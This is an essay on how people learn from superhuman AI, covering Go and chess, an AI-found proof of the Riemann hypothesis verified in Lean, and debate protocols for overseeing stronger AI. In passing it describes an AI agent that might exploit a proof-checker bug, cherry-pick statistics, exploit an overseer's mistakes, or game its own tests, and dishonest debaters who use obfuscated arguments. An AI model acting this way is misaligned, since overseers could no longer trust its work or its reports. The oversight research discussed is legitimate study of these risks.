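In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have made. If the program's move would have given a 54% chance and the actual move gave 51%, the player lost three percentage points. A smaller loss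 meant a better decision. The program generated 58 billion alternative patterns of play for the comparison.

They counted a decision as novel if nobody in the earlier records had made that move in the same situation. This definition is simpler than Hughes and colleagues', which depends on how well an observer can predict a move.

Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made novel moves more often, and those moves were more closely associated with good decisions than before. Because a novel move can easily be a mistake, this stronger association suggests that players were getting better at recognising which unusual moves were worth playing.

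A less impressive explanation is that players had memorised the program's openings. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where memorising is easiest. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation and argue that players did more than copy. They leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Players might have improved for another reason, such as quicker feedback on their mistakes, and then felt confident enough to experiment.

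Other studies show the timing and the cause more clearly. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two of them. In the first, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program was released in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

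Professionals studied AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol closely from March 2016, but the quality of play did not start to rise that year. The delay suggests that players needed more than superhuman moves to watch. They also needed a program they could use to analyze their own positions.

The second study used a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army didn't have access to the new programs, while their peers did. The peers improved, but the players in the army showed no significant improvement. The army players are an imperfect control group, because army life may affect a player's game in other ways, but the grandmaster study had no control group. A general rise in standards can't easily explain the difference between the army players and their peers.

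The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. He found that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves, and he describes the change as incremental.

His result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because he looked at only the first two moves. Most games begin with a stone at one of a few points near a corner, and after centuries of play there was apparently little for a machine to improve there. The new ideas could come later in the opening. Evidence from whole games also suggests that human and machine play have converged. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed human matches from the last 300 years, it chose the same moves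 as the players more often in more recent matches, with a steep rise from 2017.

Beheim also found that the variety of openings had recently declined, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. He doesn't attribute this to AI alone. But if everyone learns from the same few programs, players may all become stronger while having fewer independent ideas to help them notice the programs' mistakes.

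### Why the best chess players improved less

The evidence for the same effect in chess is weaker so far, although it would be expected there too. Bilalić and colleagues checked more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 in the world from 1985 to 2021, against the recommendations of the best programs. Players improved steadily throughout. Only the youngest top players had a marked spurt, in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet". The paper isn't entirely consistent, since its introduction says that these players did improve markedly at that point.

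The difference may be partly because chess players already had very strong programs to learn from. By the early 2000s, leading players said they could no longer beat the best programs running on an ordinary computer. Go professionals went from having no superhuman program to having a free one within about a year, so they had far more to gain at once. Top chess players are also already so accurate that further improvement is hard to detect.

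Chess players also had little time to learn from AlphaZero before the data ended in 2021. Google DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero, appeared in 2018.

Players can also learn from a program in ways that this measure misses. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that his playing style had become very different. A player who finds a new way to reach equally good positions has learned something, even if a program rates the moves the same as before.

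### A discovery outside board games

Go and chess players spend years on a single game, and they can quickly see from their results whether an idea works. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people could learn a machine's discovery and pass it on, and included a control group.

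Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of 12 points, joined by links that gained or lost them points. Each person had ten moves, and could see only the links that led out of the current point. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a region where each link paid 400:

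7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

People dislike losses, so the researchers expected few to find it. A small neural network found it by practising on 1,000 different networks in about five minutes, the same time people had to practise on six.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations saw the scores of five players from the generation before, picked one, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried alone. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

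In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations with machines, and nine of those populations kept it through to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Every network was new to the player, so people had to learn the general idea instead of memorising a route. In each later generation of the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of the players wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose, while almost nobody in the other populations did.

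This is stronger evidence than the grandmasters' scores because the comparison groups had the same task and similar players. It also shows that learning can fade. The mixed populations' average lead over the others fell from about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines to 229 in the last generation.

However, the strategy fits into one sentence, and people missed it because of a bias rather than its complexity. The researchers had also adjusted the task to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help, while strategies that needed long and precise sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. As with the grandmasters, the experiment shows that people can learn a machine's discovery, but not what proportion of such discoveries they could learn.

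Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people. It has to be hard enough that people wouldn't find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly effective. In computer simulations, strategies that were difficult to pass on disappeared over the generations, and so did good strategies whose results were so noisy that the simulated learners couldn't tell which players to copy.

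The last condition was easy to meet in the experiment because everyone saw the scores, and about 87% of participants copied the best player available. It is often much harder to meet in science or engineering, where people have little reason to learn a better method until they have evidence that it works.

A discovery can also be clearly valuable but teach people very little. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes better than any person can. Biologists use its predictions but, by the researchers' account, have not yet gained new intuitions about how proteins fold.

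## What happens when a result is known to be right before anyone understands it?

Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against protein shapes they have measured, so they can trust many of them without learning why proteins fold as they do. Mathematicians have seldom been able to do the same, because finding out whether a hard theorem was true usually required someone to follow an argument for it, which also taught them something about why it was true. The four-colour theorem was one partial exception. Its 1976 proof used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, but people had devised the plan and understood it. In November 2026, a mathematician released a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was certainly correct, but nobody fully understood it, including the mathematician who released it.

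### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. If the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly ½. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at any x from 2,657 upwards is less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 550 at a million.

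Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof also covered a generalised version, about a family of related functions. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but no paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to post. He had guided the early work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

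Confirming a major proof usually takes months (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but confirming the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day. Before midnight UTC on 20 November, the online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recorded that two independent programs had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, endorsed the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of full confidence in the proof.

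### What a Lean check establishes

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres and then spent years getting a computer to check his proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do it.

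In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It accepts a line that concludes B only if earlier lines supply what the rules require, such as A and "if A, then B". The check doesn't depend on who wrote the line, how they thought of it, or whether any reader would find it natural.

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code. Whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind is a separate question, and a person has to answer it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Someone might try to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

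for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. Sometimes the code also covers less than a hasty reader would assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

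Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out the statements for the Riemann hypothesis, which together with the list of axioms leave only 24 lines to read. The main statement is that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition s ≠ 1 shows how a definition can matter. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's version of the function equals about −0.977 at 1. An early draft of the formal statement left out the condition. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that draft would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. The value is not 0, so the condition changes nothing, and Lean can prove this.

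Other theorems require far more reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence by far that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

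Once people agree on the statement, the remaining checks are mechanical. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports his own tests in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it to the assumptions. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

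The kernel could have a bug. People found several in 2026, with the help of AI models that had become very good at looking for them, and some began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't seen an agent try this unless asked to. That summer he began work on a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. These programs checked an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

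So nobody had to trust Claude or understand what it had been trying to do. This is remarkably strong assurance for an AI system's work, but it covers only one sentence about the zeta function. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in the days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### What people understood twelve days later

*The architecture of the announced proof* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that make use of it. In simplified form, let G(x) measure how far the primes up to x depart from their expected pattern. A zero with real part β would make G swing up and down on a scale of x to the power β. At x = 10¹², a zero at 0.6 would cause swings on a scale of 16 million, compared with 1 million for a zero at 0.5. The proof then goes as follows:

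1. **The estimate.** Combinations of such measures stay below x^(½ + 9ε) throughout certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as one likes, and Y can be as large as one likes.
2. **The contradiction.** A zero with a real part above ½ would produce swings too large for that ceiling. Because the swings go up as well as down, a ceiling is enough and the proof needs no floor.
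3. **The reflection.** The zeros in question are arranged symmetrically about the line at ½. If there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. It chains together about √x theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For x = 10¹², that is a million lifts.

Rubinstein produced the first long explanation. He posted 164 pages on 21 November, the day after the release, and expanded them to 265 pages the next day. He wrote them with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. He shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main estimate and two smaller ones. He proves the smaller ones from published theorems, but he doesn't prove the main estimate. He reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which he proves outright, and lists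 what remains to be written.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a shorter version of the Lean proof that he had written with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that six different kernels had accepted it. The two versions use different releases of Mathlib, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who also checked both, points out that nobody has formally shown that the underlying definitions are equivalent. This hardly matters for the truth of the hypothesis, since each version proves it separately.

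Sernau showed that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, but his shorter version was still code. His second edition, for people who wanted to read it, has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to follow. The table assumes, very generously, that a reader takes in one line a minute for 2,080 hours a year.

| What there is to read | Lines | Reading time |
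|---|---|---|
| Statements and axioms | 24 | 24 minutes |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 | 32 weeks |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 | 2.4 years |
| The original release | 17 million | 136 years |

By 1 December, Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, could give a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, almost too many for the lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 4 December).

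On 2 December, the mathematician Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation that builds on Alpöge and Claude's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's exposition. It starts from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes and needs that sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz shows that these widely spaced samples preserve every indication of a zero to the right of the critical line. She also combines the remaining arithmetic into a single, cleaner estimate, but states that she doesn't derive the bound on one part of it.

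After twelve days, a patient number theorist could learn from these accounts how the contradiction works and what the estimate has to achieve. But both Rubinstein and Holtz leave out steps in the argument for the estimate, and those steps are only in the Lean code. They probably contain most of what is new in the proof.

These gaps are less worrying than they would be in an ordinary manuscript, where one unproved step can invalidate the whole argument. Readers can study the second half of the proof first and rely on the estimate in the meantime, because the kernels have checked it. But that guarantee covers only the code, so if an expositor mistranslates one of the thirteen hypotheses into English, the Lean check won't reveal the mistake.

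A very long formal proof can still be well understood. In September 2026, Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, nearly as many as Alpöge's. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it follows an exposition that three mathematicians wrote in 1995. Specialists had understood that argument for three decades, so the code made the result more certain and left little to explain. With the Riemann hypothesis, the certainty came first, and people have to work backwards from it to understand the proof.

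### A result that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture fell in July 2026, and no one needed Lean to be sure of it. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn n complex numbers into n others using only addition and multiplication. In two variables, one such map is:

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The map also has an inverse, which recovers the input from the output (u, v) using y = v and x = u − v². The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

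A counterexample that people found with Anthropic's Fable model shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check it in three variables, a person calculates nine derivatives, combines them into a determinant and confirms that the variables cancel, leaving a nonzero constant. The person then confirms that two different points give the same output, which means the map can't have an inverse. Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

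He still thought it needed digesting. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says "proof digestion" includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a result, and finally giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Someone who has checked the determinant knows that the conjecture is false and has a counterexample, but she may not know why that map has such an unusual property or how anyone might have thought of it. She would need to know this to construct more examples, or to attack the two-variable case, which a counterexample in three variables doesn't settle. In the language of open-endedness, she has verified an artifact without getting better at predicting the next one.

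So a short result can leave people nearly as much to understand as a long one, but they can check all of the Jacobian counterexample themselves.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible as well as correct, so that experts can grasp its ideas and pass them on. Their main reason is that a proof is special because a reader can, in principle, go through it herself and come to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else's word.

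De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why such proofs work anyway is that someone could, in principle, formalize them. This makes ordinary proof look like an approximation of a formal ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider this view and ask what they wanted from proofs in the first place.

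They are right that Alpöge's release explained almost nothing on the day it appeared. Their point about trust is less convincing. Dozens of people ran the check on their own machines, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it. Relying on several independently written kernels is closer to relying on a calculator than to taking a colleague's word. Mathematicians also often do take a colleague's word. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and most people who use the theorem have read very few of them.

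But an expert who doubts part of the classification can read that part and understand it instead of taking it on trust. No one could do that with 17 million lines of code. Sernau's edition and the expositions have begun to make it possible, which suggests that De Toffoli and Duede's objection applies to this proof as it stood in November, not to formal proof in general.

What mathematicians reward has more practical consequences than whether they use the word "proof", which is partly a matter of definition. On 11 September 2026, before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem had only ever been a proxy for understanding.

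Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for learning something new, because a person could hardly solve one without new ideas or publish the solution without explaining them. An AI system can now produce the solution without the explanation, so a solution implies less about what people have learned. The language model in the programming experiment similarly learned to pass its own tests without writing better programs, but here the score is accurate, because the theorem is true.

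In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) says he would like mathematicians to define a "motivated explanation", one that makes the ideas seem natural to a reader. He would also like them to give new and compelling explanations the kind of credit they have historically given to proofs of open problems. Holtz's paper could then count for as much as the original release.

Other mathematicians expect understanding to follow without much trouble. Alpöge predicted that people would simplify the argument massively, and said he intended to learn it properly and write it up. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to explaining the argument's new ideas. An earlier case gives this view some support. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof, with a gap in it, that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians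 mostly ignored it. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

The Riemann proof also seems to be built from known kinds of mathematics, which is reassuring. Tao had said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before, and in October he suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador recalls these forecasts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Zador is not a mathematician, but the proof's known tools, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, fit his description. Specialists who already know these tools can study how Claude combined them without first learning a new type of mathematics.

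It took only twelve days to get from an unreadable release to a short, nearly complete derivation. But this was about as favourable as a case could be, because number theorists were eager to know how the proof worked and Anthropic's own staff helped to shorten it. The four-hundredth paper in a batch of 722 will attract much less interest. If AI systems keep producing correct results at that rate, mathematicians may understand the famous ones within months and never get to most of the others. People could still cite those theorems and build on them, but nobody would learn anything from their proofs.

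### Confidence without a proof

Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37 moment. The comparison fits the surprise well but the evidence less well, because nobody ever proved that move 37 was right. The evidence for the move is that AlphaGo won the game and later programs largely agreed with its choice.

Mathematicians used to have that weaker sort of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked about 12 trillion zeros, and every one was on the line. They had good reason not to settle for this. The standard formula for estimating the number of primes, which gives 130 too many below a million, also overestimates at every other value anyone has computed. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes underestimate, and the best calculations put the first such case near 10³¹⁶, which no computer could ever have reached by counting primes.

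A program's record in games has the same limitation. If a program wins all of its first 1,000 games, its chance of losing a game is probably below 0.3%, because a program with that chance of losing would win all 1,000 only about 5% of the time. But this calculation holds only for opponents like those the program has already met, and not for one who deliberately searches for a weakness.

KataGo, the Go program that would have played move 37 almost exactly as AlphaGo did, had an excellent record. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, without playing good Go. The second program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too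 late to save it, though any decent club player would have seen the danger.

People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In a 2024 follow-up study, the researchers tested several defences, including repeated training against new attacks, and found that newly trained opponents could still beat all of them.

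KataGo had played millions of training games, but almost all were against copies of itself, and none of those copies played like that. More games of the same kind would have improved its record without exposing the flaw. A formal proof would have ruled the flaw out, but nobody knows how to state formally, let alone prove, that a Go program evaluates every position correctly. Understanding the network might have been enough, because someone who knew how it determined whether a group was safe could have asked whether that method worked for rings.

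Engineers face the same problem with designs that work for unknown reasons. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using at most 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. Over thousands of generations, the algorithm tested random variations on the real chip and kept the best ones. The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

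Thompson couldn't explain how the circuit worked. Several cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It apparently depended on physical effects in the silicon that designers normally try to suppress. When he loaded the same design onto a different part of the same chip, its performance dropped. It also became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, which was about ten degrees Celsius wide.

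## Can an overseer judge work it could not have produced?

Thompson could at least test his circuit by playing tones to it. A research report or long-term plan often has no decisive test or formal proof, so someone has to read it and judge its quality. If a superhuman system wrote it, that reader could not have written it.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives A a reward, B(y). She wants the reward to match U(y), the output's real value to her, so that A earns the most by doing its best work. This works only if A can't predict where her estimate of U(y) is wrong, since otherwise it may earn more by exploiting her mistakes. The problem can arise even when the overseer is more capable than the agent.

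A student might copy a paragraph from an obscure book. Her professor is a much better writer, but he can't tell because only she knows where it came from. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk with an AI agent that does social science. The agent could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising one. If there is nothing to find and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 200 tests will produce about ten false alarms. The finished paper could look just like an honest one, though anyone who saw the full list of tests would spot the trick.

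### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one because the checker has to consider only one candidate. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check for the same reason.

The advantage can disappear when the claim is that something is absent. A programmer needs to hide only one flaw in a million lines of code, while a reviewer has to rule out flaws throughout the code. No single calculation shows that a drug has no rare side effects or that a plan has no hidden purpose.

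### How a debate helps a weaker judge

A reviewer who can't check everything might use a second AI model to find where to look. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one wins. Training rewards the winner.

Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices and the judge has time to read only one. One model, Alice, puts their total at $500,000, and the other, Bob, disputes it.

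1. Alice gives separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. These must add up to $500,000.
2. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob chooses that half.
3. Alice splits it again, and Bob chooses again.
4. After ten rounds, one invoice is left. Alice has put it at $730, and the judge reads $370.

The judge has checked ten simple additions and one invoice. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct figures throughout, and Bob would have lost whichever half he chose.

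A debate about software can work much the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step, then to a library this step uses, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

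*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the number of transcript bits she must inspect, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex problems. But the judge in the invoice example never looked at the other 1,023 invoices. She relied on Bob to find the wrong half each time, which he could do by adding up the figures, and many arguments offer no such way to find the error.

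### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They changed the rules to stop cheating such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

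Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has managed to factor it. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but may have to factor the number to say which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

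Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for a prime. Their physics examples looked far more like honest arguments. To build one, the debater chooses a subclaim that sounds reasonable and would support the wrong answer, but is only about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After many such choices, the false subclaims can support almost anything.

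If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she must check 950. The flawed argument looks nearly identical to her to a correct one of the same length, because all but one of its steps are right.

The same work raises a problem for discoveries in particular, because experts can be justifiably confident of many things that they can't quickly prove to a layperson in steps she can check. They may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a feel for which approaches work. A superhuman system could have far more knowledge of this kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the problem in terms of computation. An argument may be short in a form that an AI can check, but too long for the AI ever to write out in a form people can check.

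### Making the debater show where the doubt is wrong

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim next. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice earns reward by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

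Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, but neither model knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't improve on those estimates, so she can't reliably point to an error in them and gets very little reward. An honest Alice, who knows the right answers, can show where Bob's doubts are mistaken.

This works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't do much damage to the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

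probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

An argument is more stable when ρ is lower. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 20, so a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can give the conclusion up to a 20% chance of error. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of 99 studies and 66 support it, ρ is only about 4.

Li and colleagues use the same example in a simpler protocol from October 2026, in which Bob may either reject an argument as too sensitive or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support a conclusion, but most of the 99 don't. Then she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, being wrong about one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can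 instead reject the argument as too sensitive, and Alice loses the debate.

Under the newer protocol, honest play is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does, while the 2025 protocol guarantees only that honesty wins on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

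The 2025 result depends on several other assumptions:

- **Alice knows the answers.** An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, as well as the original question.
- **Bob can keep up.** Bob must have access to the same abilities as Alice and can need much more computation. The proof's limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With three subclaims this is 512, but with ten it is about a billion.
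- **People get the last step right.** The proofs treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so they don't protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

The researchers redefined stability because the main theorem in the first version had an error, and the July 2026 revision gives the corrected proof.

Both protocols can reject a correct argument if it isn't stable. This is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it means that the protocols remove the incentive to use obfuscated arguments without protecting long, delicate, correct arguments that look like them. A mathematical proof is an extreme case, since every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. That would still leave no way to verify a discovery outside mathematics that depends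 on one long chain of reasoning.

### What happens when people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 human judges recruited online. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each question had one true and one false statement, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. Other judges could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

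| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Individual judges improved by a statistically significant amount, but their final score of 57.6% (53 correct answers out of 92) is close enough to 50% that they could easily have reached it by guessing. The gap between that score and the single adviser's 48.8% could also be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes laypeople reliable judges of science.

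Having the judges vote improved accuracy more than having them discuss a debate with each other afterwards, which hardly changed it. The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total, so an organisation that relied on them would have to settle the rest in some other way.

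A single adviser is closer than a debate to how most people use AI today, but it can obscure the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this caused many of the judges' errors. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence from a single adviser as from a debate.

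Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

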